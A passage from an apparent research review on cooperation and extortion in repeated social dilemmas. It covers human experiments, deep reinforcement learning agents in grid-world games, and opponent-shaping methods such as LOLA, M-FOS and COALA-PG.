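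A typical player earned about 19 cents per round, or a little over €9 in 49 rounds, so winning the bonus more than doubled their earnings. The bonus also gave players who could win it a reason to care about being ahead of their partner. Extortion succeeds for a similar reason in the smallest simulated populations, where copying depends mainly on who is ahead of whom.

Becks and Milinski use the word "extortion" cautiously. One of their criteria for classifying a player as extortion-like was earning at least 10% more than the partner, so the higher earnings are partly built into the definition. The payoffs also didn't fit strict extortion in every condition. These players behaved roughly as extortioners do, but they could have produced the same data without using a zero-determinant strategy.

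Students were also less willing to play again with extortion-like partners than with generous ones. After the game, they rated their willingness from 1 (very willing) to 7 (not at all). Extortion-like players received an average rating of 5.1 in pairs where only one player could win the bonus, while generous players received 2.0 in pairs without a bonus. People who could choose their partners would probably avoid extortioners, which is another reason why results from fixed pairs may not carry over to a larger group.

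The power to replace a partner can have the opposite effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski gave some players this power and classified 13 of these 29 players as extortionate. The extortionate players cooperated in 37% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59%. They averaged 27.1 cents per round and their partners 16.1 cents, while equally powerful players who didn't extort averaged 22.1 cents. Extortion was profitable here without any bonus, perhaps because a partner who resisted risked being replaced.

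People may choose an extortioner to represent them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues studied a group game in which subgroups elected representatives to decide how much to contribute towards a shared target. Voters favoured representatives who contributed less than their share and got the other representatives to make up the difference.

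In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that subjects tried to extort each other in several versions of a repeated social dilemma, but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other versions, attempts at extortion only made cooperation break down.

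## Deep reinforcement learning agents in grid-world dilemmas

In the games so far, a player cooperates or defects by choosing one of two moves, and the rules fix which move is which. Cooperation in everyday life usually takes many steps and some skill. Two fishing crews that share a lake, for example, have to learn where the fish are, how much they can take without emptying the lake, and what the other crew is doing, so a crew that wants to cooperate may still do it badly. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that the two-move game leaves all of this out. In real dilemmas, cooperation comes in degrees, each side can see what the other is starting to do, and nobody sees the whole situation. They therefore studied agents in grid worlds, simple two-dimensional video games where players see coloured squares and move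 one square at a time.

### Cooperation as a learned policy

A grid world is a kind of Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, such as the positions of all the players and objects. Each player sees part of the state and picks an action, and the actions and chance determine the rewards and the next state. The two-move prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with only one state.

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperation and one that counts as defection. Take a policy C from the first set and a policy D from the second. Let V(X, Y) be the expected discounted reward of a player who follows X while the other follows Y, from a given starting state. This gives the four familiar payoffs:

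R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least some starting states, R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S. Leibo and colleagues call T > R "greed" and P > S "fear". The prisoner's dilemma has both, but the definition also covers chicken, which has only greed, and stag hunt, which has only fear and where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

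Trained policies are not labelled as cooperative or defecting, so the researcher has to classify them using a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one as defecting, and those in between as neither. The researcher then draws policies from both sets, has them play whole episodes against each other, and averages the rewards for each pairing until the four average payoffs stabilise. The resulting payoff table describes only the policies found in training, so a more skilful defector could change it.

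### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Removing a player earns no points directly but leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The measure of defection was how often an agent fired.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and each wolf gets more for a joint capture than for a lone one. The measure of cooperation was the average number of wolves present at a capture.

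Each agent was a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The network estimated the value of eight actions from a picture of the nearby squares. Both agents were naive learners, like those that drift towards defection in the matrix game.

After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents fired most when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, a larger capture radius and a larger bonus for joint captures led the wolves to hunt together more. Some wolves met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

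Leibo and colleagues built the payoff tables using cooperators from settings that had produced peaceful or joint behaviour and defectors from settings that had produced the opposite. Most of the Gathering settings that were dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, chicken and stag hunts, depending on the settings. The two games responded differently to a change in the agents, whereas a theory based only on payoffs would treat them alike whenever they had the same kind of table.

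| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Future rewards count for more | Rises | Rises |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Falls | Falls |
| Larger neural network | Rises | Falls |

The explanation for the last row is that a different behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes good aim. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, but hunting together requires an agent to keep track of its partner. The larger network therefore made it easier to learn defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. This explanation fits the results from both games, but Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes and didn't test it separately. If it is right, making agents more capable can increase or reduce cooperation, depending on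 the game.

Discounting has the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience supports cooperation because future punishment matters more to a patient player. The agents in Gathering responded only to what they could currently see, so they couldn't remember an attack and retaliate later. Patience mainly made them more willing to spend time removing a rival in return for extra apples afterwards.

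### Cleanup and Harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied two five-player games that later researchers have used repeatedly. In Cleanup, each apple is worth 1 point, but apples grow only if the water supply is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and every episode begins with too much of it for apples to grow. Cleaning earns nothing and keeps a player away from the apples, so each player does best if the others clean, which economists call a public goods dilemma.

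Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which each player is tempted to use up a shared resource. An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. A player who takes the last apple in a patch gains one point but ruins the patch for everyone. In both games, a player can also give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

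The four payoffs of a two-player dilemma can't describe one with five players, so Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which shows what one player would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the others. To draw it, they had to create cooperators and defectors artificially, by preventing some Harvest agents from picking apples in sparse areas and taking away some Cleanup agents' ability to clean. The diagrams confirmed that both games are dilemmas. Ordinary self-interested agents, trained with a policy-gradient method, did badly as a group in both.

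### Guilt, envy and influence

Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were trying to maximise. They borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

subjective reward = own reward − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The weight a represents envy and b represents guilt. Players get apples at different times, so the agents compared running totals that gave older rewards progressively less weight. The best results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05.

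In the conventional prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0, so the guilt term reduces the 5 to 5 − 5b. If b is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector, so the designer has in effect given the agents an easier game, a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

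Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help, because fining a free-rider does little to make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a great deal, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent immediately fined the others when they took too many apples, though the group lost a huge share of its reward to fines.

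The benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal. This suggests that these signals help mainly by turning a distant harm into an immediate penalty, which is easier to learn from. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt sustained cooperation only when most of the group had it.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for changing what others did, rather than for fairness. After each move, the program calculates the probabilities of another agent's possible actions given that move, and their average probabilities across the moves the agent could have made instead. The bonus is a standard measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For example, if the other agent can only turn left or right, and the move raises the chance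 of turning left from 50% to 90%, the bonus is 0.37 before weighting.

Groups with this bonus collected more in both Cleanup and Harvest than groups without it. In one Cleanup run, an agent with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, so its neighbours could learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see. The bonus produced cooperation in these two games but does not guarantee it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also influence another by getting in its way.

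### Paying others to cooperate

Agents could also reward each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at this. An incentive changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later, so the giver loses reward and sees no benefit. In the paper's method, each agent has a separate rule for giving incentives. The agents play an episode, the recipients update their policies using the incentives, and everyone plays again. Each giver then adjusts its rule according to how the recipients' updates changed the giver's own reward from the game.

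The first test of agents with payment rules was a small game called Escape Room, where one player must pull a lever and lose 1 point so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary learners never solved the game, but agents with payment rules came close to the best possible total of 9. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner.

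Two such agents also learned mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner ended up cooperating while the reward-giving agent defected. This differs from Press and Dyson's extortion because the cooperator receives rewards on top of the game's payoffs. Still, the defector uses its influence over the other agent's learning to get the higher payoff in the game, and Yang and colleagues say that preventing such misuse is an open problem.

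In larger groups, if another agent will reward the cleaners, an agent does better by keeping its own points and still enjoying the apples. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a second-order social dilemma and analyses it in a one-round game with ten players. Contributors give points towards a shared good, defectors don't, and punishers contribute and also give up 0.35 points for each defector they punish. Contributors benefit from the punishment as much as punishers do, without giving up the extra points. If each of the other nine players defects with probability 1/3, a punisher scores on average 1.05 points less than a contributor. Learners therefore stop punishing, and defection then becomes the better choice again.

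Cooperation became stable from some starting points when punishers also punished contributors who didn't punish. But this only works if the agents already have that rule, and Dong and colleagues wanted a method that agents could learn with. They added a training term that pushes agents who behave similarly in the game to reward and punish others similarly, so that one apple-picker can't easily leave the rewarding to another. In Cleanup with five players, some agents began rewarding cleaners after about 2 million steps, and the group's reward then rose and fell as others left the rewarding to them. By about 3.9 million steps, the added term had stabilised cooperation, and three agents collected apples and rewarded the two that cleaned. Without the term, performance dropped sharply, especially in larger groups.

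These experiments also let an agent give another a reward of 1 while losing only 0.1 itself. Dong and colleagues set the loss this low because they found that agents did not give rewards when it was higher. Agents that had to give up the full amount would face a harder second-order dilemma.

### Reciprocity from learned policies

Tit-for-tat requires no change to anyone's rewards, but a player using it must be able to recognise a defection, and in a grid world no single move counts as a defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solve this by measuring defection in points. They first train two pairs of policies in self-play. The agents in one pair are rewarded only for their own points and learn to defect, while those in the other are rewarded for the sum of both players' points and learn to cooperate.

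During the game, their agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates how the game would continue after the partner's actual move and after the cooperative one, and records the partner's gain as a debt. Once the debt passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

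One of their test games was Coins, in which two players on a five-by-five board each get 1 point for picking up a coin of either colour. If a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

| Strategy in Coins | Score against itself | Change in own score if a defector faces it instead of another defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
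| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Defect forever after any unexpected move | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Reciprocate according to points | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The third column compares the strategy's score against a defector with a defector's score against another defector. The strategy that reacts to moves instead of points did no better than constant defection, because two cooperators can take different routes to the same coins and each difference triggers retaliation. The reciprocating agent tolerated harmless differences, and it was the only strategy that gave its partner a higher score for cooperating than for defecting. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against it in Coins, the new agent learned to cooperate. They couldn't get the same result in a modified version of the video game Pong, where training was unstable.

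This method requires access to the partner's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that doesn't. The agent learns the value of each move to itself and learns to predict its partner's response. It then estimates the partner's payoff by reversing the roles in its own value function. Adding this estimate, weighted by w, to the agent's own value gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one.

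The prisoner's dilemma used here has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of w. In a single round, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w to the agent and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting 1 + w. When w is above 1/3, cooperating is worth more in both cases, even if the partner never cooperates, so the purely cooperative version of the agent is easy to exploit. Against a learner trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, it averaged 0.7 points and its partner 3.7.

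The full method therefore switches between the two policies. The agent adds up how far its partner's moves fall short of what a cooperative partner would have given it. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. The table gives the two players' combined scores when one of them is a PPO learner. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, both receive the lower number, and whoever named it takes 2 points from the other.

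| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pretrained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent still in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The result in the last column is the most impressive, because the agent taught its partner to cooperate while still learning what cooperation and defection were. Its direction is less surprising, because a patient naive learner also learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Morri and colleagues didn't test the switching agent against partners that were also trying to influence it.

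Their results were weaker in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup that Meulemans and colleagues designed for agents that take account of each other's learning. Two PPO learners scored a combined 14 points, a PPO learner and the switching agent scored 16, and a PPO learner and the purely cooperative agent scored 18, with large variation between runs. The switching agent punished its partner by temporarily disabling it, which also stopped the partner from cleaning. The method covers only two players, because with more it's harder to punish only the defector.

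### How much the designer decides

Most of these methods obtain cooperation by adding something to what an agent is trained to maximise, such as guilt, a bonus for influence, or the other player's payoff. But the choice of learning algorithm can also keep selfish agents from ruining a shared resource. Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023), in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave two agents a single patch of apples and rewarded each only for the apples it ate. Agents trained with PPO and with a form of deep Q-learning kept destroying the patch. Agents that learned a predictive model of the game and used it to train their policies waited when one apple was left.

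Although these agents were patient, their models predicted attacks on the other player, whose absence left more apples and less danger. They might count as defectors under the measure used in Gathering but would count as cooperators under one based on preserving the patch.

The designer also decides what a good outcome is. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as whatever maximises the sum of the two players' points, but note that this is natural only in symmetric games. In CleanUp-Lite, Morri and colleagues found that an algorithm trained on the combined reward achieved a high total, but the agents' shares were very unequal.

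Because the researcher controls everything in a grid world, these experiments are good evidence about causes within a particular game. For example, scarcity made Gathering agents more aggressive, and removing one training term brought back the free-riding over payments. But the experiments are poor evidence about how often separately built agents would cooperate, because Hughes and colleagues searched for the weights on guilt and envy that worked best, and Jaques and colleagues reported the best settings they had tried. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) surveyed the wider field in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* and similarly found that many studies rely on unrealistic assumptions or don't generalise to other settings.

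### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can become so well adapted to each other that they fail with anyone else. This matters for self-driving cars, for example, because a manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 tests for this problem. Agents may train in a game for as long as their developers like, but in the test they meet players they have never encountered and can't learn any further. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 250 tests in more than 50 games, including versions of Cleanup, Harvest, Coins and the prisoner's dilemma.

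In some tests the trained agents are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In others they are the minority and have to adapt to how the rest of the group behaves. The 2021 version also filled some games entirely with copies of a single agent, which is a hard test for groups that divide up the work. If one agent has learned only to clean and another only to pick apples, five copies of the apple-picker will run out of apples because none of them cleans.

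Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own reward. Hughes and colleagues had already warned that agents trained on a shared reward adapt to their teammates' results. In the matrix game, rewarding each learner with the sum of the payoffs leads to full cooperation, but this result assumes that both learners are rewarded that way. An agent trained on the sum has had no reason to learn how to respond to a partner that exploits it.

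Melting Pot's main score, however, counts only the rewards of the agents under test, so an agent can score high by exploiting trusting strangers rather than cooperating. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring how the strangers' rewards change when the tested agents join them, as an indication of how such agents might affect people.

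## Agents trained to influence how others learn

Learning-aware agents, unlike naive learners, consider how their behaviour changes what their partners learn. Researchers use the term "opponent shaping" for attempts to steer another agent's learning. The payment rules that Yang and colleagues tested in Cleanup were an early form of it, but most opponent-shaping agents cannot offer payments and must steer their partners with ordinary moves in the game.

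### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ stand for all the numbers in X's policy and θ₂ for those in Y's, and let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected returns, which depend on both policies. A naive X moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes instead that Y is about to take one naive learning step, which follows Y's own return:

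Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here η is Y's learning rate. X then tries to raise the return it will get after Y has taken this step. For small steps, that return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Next, X differentiates this expression with respect to θ₁. The first part gives the naive gradient. In the second part, both Δθ₂ and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ depend on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues keep only the dependence through Δθ₂, because that is where X influences Y's learning. X therefore moves θ₁ in the direction

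∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The last factor measures how a change in X's policy would affect the direction in which Y learns. The factor before it measures how much X gains when Y's policy moves in a given direction. Their product pushes X towards behaviour that rewards Y for learning to act in ways that benefit X. An agent that only predicted Y's next step and chose the best reply would lack this term.

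The extra term can also favour defection. In the earlier calculation, two players without memory each cooperate half the time and receive the conventional payoffs. X's payoff rises at a rate of 3.5 as Y's probability of cooperating increases. Y's gradient is −(1 + x), where x is X's probability of cooperating, so Y has a stronger incentive to defect when X cooperates more. The extra term is therefore −3.5η, so a LOLA agent without memory would learn to defect even faster than a naive one.

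Now let X remember Y's last move, and let r be the amount by which Y's cooperation raises the probability that X cooperates in the next round. If Y's behaviour is fixed, raising r without changing X's overall rate of cooperation doesn't change X's payoff, so a naive X has no reason to become more responsive. But Y's gradient is now −(1 + x) + r(4 − y), where x and y are the players' probabilities of cooperating, and it rises by 3.5 for each unit of r. X gains 3.5 from Y's cooperation, so the extra term in LOLA's update for r is 3.5 × 3.5 × η = 12.25η. A LOLA agent therefore becomes more responsive, and once r is above 0.43, Y gains by cooperating more.

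### What LOLA achieved and what it needs

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. In 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for the naive pairs. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes the result as showing that self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes if they have the right learning rule.

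A separate comparison shows what each player would earn by switching rules. The table gives the row player's average.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player earns more with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its partner uses, so both players have an incentive to adopt it. Foerster and colleagues also tested a second-order version, which assumes its partner will take a LOLA step rather than a naive one. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, it got −1.17, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA got. They took this as a sign that players wouldn't get into an arms race of ever deeper anticipation, but they tested only gradient-based rules and expected that a wider search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

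LOLA requires X to know Y's current parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and to calculate second derivatives. In a game described by five probabilities per player, a computer can calculate the derivatives exactly. When Foerster and colleagues estimated them from sampled play instead, the probability of tit-for-tat fell to 66.4%. In the grid-world game Coins, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves.

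LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The assumption did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but led to heavy losses in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which a player who goes straight gains 1 point if the other swerves, and each loses 100 if they crash. LOLA agents soon committed to going straight to teach their partners to swerve. This worked against naive learners, which lost nearly a point per round, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

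### Whole episodes as rounds

Lu and colleagues avoided both the second derivatives and the assumption of a naive partner. Their method, M-FOS, treats shaping as an outer game in which each round is a whole episode of the original game. At the start of a round, the agent sees both players' current policies and chooses its own policy for that round's episode. Its reward is what it earns in that episode. The other player then updates its policy by its own method before the next round.

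In the prisoner's dilemma, the outer game lasted 100 rounds. An agent that maximises its total reward over those rounds may give up points early to influence its partner's learning and score more later. The agent treats the partner's learning as part of how the outer game works, so it can learn by ordinary trial and error. It doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule or payoffs. It did see the partner's policy in the matrix games, but in Coins it saw only past play.

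| M-FOS trained against | M-FOS's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA agent | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than if it had always defected, which would have earned it at least −2 per round. No fixed extortionate strategy can push a player that finds its best reply below what it would earn by always defecting. M-FOS did so by changing its strategy as the learner learned. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and a defecting one, so the learner kept adjusting to a policy that M-FOS would soon drop.

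Lu and colleagues then gave M-FOS a stronger partner, which could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate a near-optimal reply before each episode. Against this partner, M-FOS settled on policies that kept the two players' payoffs close to a linear relationship in its own favour, and averaged −0.71. M-FOS found this approximation of Press and Dyson's extortion without being programmed with it, and Lu and colleagues believe it was the first learning algorithm to do so.

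The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, and reported the better score for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but with PPO it scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation. The genetic algorithm's result still confirms Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that a wider search could exploit LOLA.

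To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues had to control which opponents each agent faced during training. Each agent played only naive learners at first, and the chance of meeting another M-FOS agent then rose gradually to 100%. By the end, the agents mostly played tit-for-tat with each other. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training M-FOS against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents to shape each other produces reciprocity. Lu and colleagues chose the gradual schedule to make training more stable, but they didn't explain why practice at exploiting naive learners should prepare agents to cooperate.

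M-FOS uses separate policies for the outer game and the original one. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced SHAPER, which combines them in a single recurrent network, one that carries a memory from step to step. The memory lasts across episodes, so the network can detect signs of its partner's learning in the history of play. SHAPER doesn't need to see the partner's policy. It is trained with evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of a network and move the network towards those that score well.

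### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explained why learning-aware agents sometimes cooperate. They began with the five-probability prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate every gradient exactly, and varied whom the agents trained with.

In the first experiment, a learning-aware agent trained against naive learners. It learned a policy similar to Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies and used it to force the naive learners into unfair cooperation. This happened even when the agent started by always defecting, a position that two naive learners can't escape. The learning-aware agent could learn from many episodes that a more responsive policy would gradually make its partner cooperate.

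They then trained two of these extortioners on each other, and both became cooperative, whereas two fixed extortioners end up in mutual defection. Mutual defection breaks down during training because, as the earlier calculation showed, a single cooperative move against an extortioner raises a player's score on average, even if the player otherwise always defects. Against Press and Dyson's example with an extortion factor of 3, such a player gains 1.15 points from the move. A second copy of the extortioner gains 3.25, because both players may go on cooperating for a while. The evidence that the agents go on to reach full cooperation comes from the simulations, not from this calculation.

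When Meulemans and colleagues trained naive and learning-aware agents together in a mixed group, with every agent playing every other, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another. Playing naive learners moved them from defection towards extortion, and playing each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation. Mutual defection was not a Nash equilibrium in the mixed group, because an agent could always gain by shaping the naive members. A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. These agents changed their policies only after many episodes, so none of them saw a partner learn during the episodes it trained on. They therefore had no evidence that defecting would affect a partner's later behaviour, or that tit-for-tat could teach a partner to cooperate.

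This explains why Lu and colleagues' schedule worked. M-FOS agents first learned to extort by playing naive learners, and their later games against each other turned that extortion into reciprocity. It also means that replacing the last naive learners in a population with more sophisticated ones could remove the pressure that leads the rest to cooperate.

### Why looking further ahead made LOLA worse

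Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate without any naive learners present. This is consistent with the account above because, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, each agent models its partner as a naive learner, calculating how one that started from the partner's current policy would change. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled learner remains close to the real partner. The calculation therefore combines both pressures, since the agent shapes a naive learner while responding to another agent that is trying to shape it.

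When a LOLA agent looks many steps ahead, its model of the partner becomes so different from the real partner that the agent no longer responds to the partner's actual policy. In Meulemans and colleagues' simulations, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but got low rewards when they looked many steps ahead.

Meulemans and colleagues fixed a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and let a new naive learner train against it. The policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation, so it hadn't learned to defect unconditionally. The two LOLA agents had done badly because each was trying to extort the other. Their rewards improved when Meulemans and colleagues added a missing term, the ordinary gradient against the partner's current policy. Forecasting a naive partner's learning more accurately can therefore make both players worse off when the partner isn't naive.

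### Counting rewards correctly

To test their account with neural networks, Meulemans and colleagues needed an agent that could learn to shape others from sampled play alone. Naive learners usually play a batch of episodes in parallel and then update their policy using all of them. With 16 episodes in a batch, a single move by the shaping agent contributes only a sixteenth of the evidence for the update, but the update changes the learner's behaviour in all 16 episodes of the next batch.

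Their method, COALA-PG, accounts for this by dividing the reward still to come in the current episode by the batch size and averaging rewards from later episodes over the whole batch. M-FOS's training rule leaves out the division, so with a batch of 16 it gives rewards from the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to those from later episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected against naive learners from the start, while COALA-PG agents first taught the learners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end of the 20 episodes. Lu and colleagues did not have this problem in the prisoner's dilemma because they calculated payoffs exactly rather than estimating them from samples.

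COALA-PG agents reproduced the three earlier results. They extorted naive learners, cooperated with each other after training in a mixed group, and failed to cooperate when the group contained no naive learners. In the mixed group, three quarters of their opponents were naive. The agents had to work out from each opponent's moves which kind it was. With the M-FOS rule, the same networks in the same mixed group all ended up defecting.

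The second test was CleanUp-Lite, the two-player version of Cleanup. A COALA-PG agent got its naive partner to do more cleaning and to fire its disabling beam less often. The naive partner still earned more than it did with agents trained by the other methods, because the water was cleaner and more apples grew. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group earned more with each other than agents trained by the other methods did. They also shared the cleaning more evenly and rarely fired their beams.

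In the mixed group, each naive learner started as a copy of one of the learning-aware agents, because learning this game from scratch would have taken too long. The experiment therefore shows that learning-aware agents can shape partners that already play competently. Each condition had only five runs, but the advantage over the other methods was clear.

### Cooperation without designated naive learners

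In all of these experiments, the researcher decides which agents learn quickly and which learn slowly enough to observe the others. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used in-context learning, in which a network that reads the whole history of an episode can adapt to its partner during that episode without changing its weights. Such an agent behaves like a fast learner within each episode and a slow one across episodes, as training adjusts its weights.

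The agents played a prisoner's dilemma that lasted 100 rounds. Each agent spent half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a memory-one player whose five probabilities of cooperating were chosen at random. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. They learned by standard methods that treat the other player as part of the environment, with no second derivatives, outer game or model of how anyone else learns. One version used an ordinary policy-gradient method, and the other learned to predict the course of the game and chose moves using those predictions. Both versions reached cooperation in results averaged over ten random seeds.

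Two changes to the training made the agents defect instead. One removed the random memory-one players, which left two learners with no reason to develop a general ability to adapt. The other identified the partner at the start of each episode, by giving the agent the memory-one player's probabilities or a flag that marked another learner. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent given this information doesn't need to infer what its partner is like from the partner's moves. It can learn one policy for each memory-one player and another for fellow learners, and if the second policy doesn't adapt, fellow learners can't shape it.

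Weis and colleagues checked this explanation one step at a time. First, they trained an agent only against random memory-one players, and it learned to identify each new opponent and move towards the best reply within an episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to take the larger share of the rewards by exploiting the way the first agent adapted, which is extortion. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each episode, each extortioner pushed the other towards cooperation, and training reinforced this change until both were cooperative.

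This is strong evidence for the mechanism because each step depends on the one before, and the experiment could have failed at any of them. It also shows that adaptability can leave an agent open to extortion even when it is no longer training, since the second agent extorted the first after its weights were frozen. The same adaptability led to cooperation only when both agents could keep learning.

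The experiments used small networks and only one game, the prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues suggest that large models might cooperate for the same reason, since they also learn in context and train on varied behaviour, but these experiments don't test that.

### A learning rule found by search

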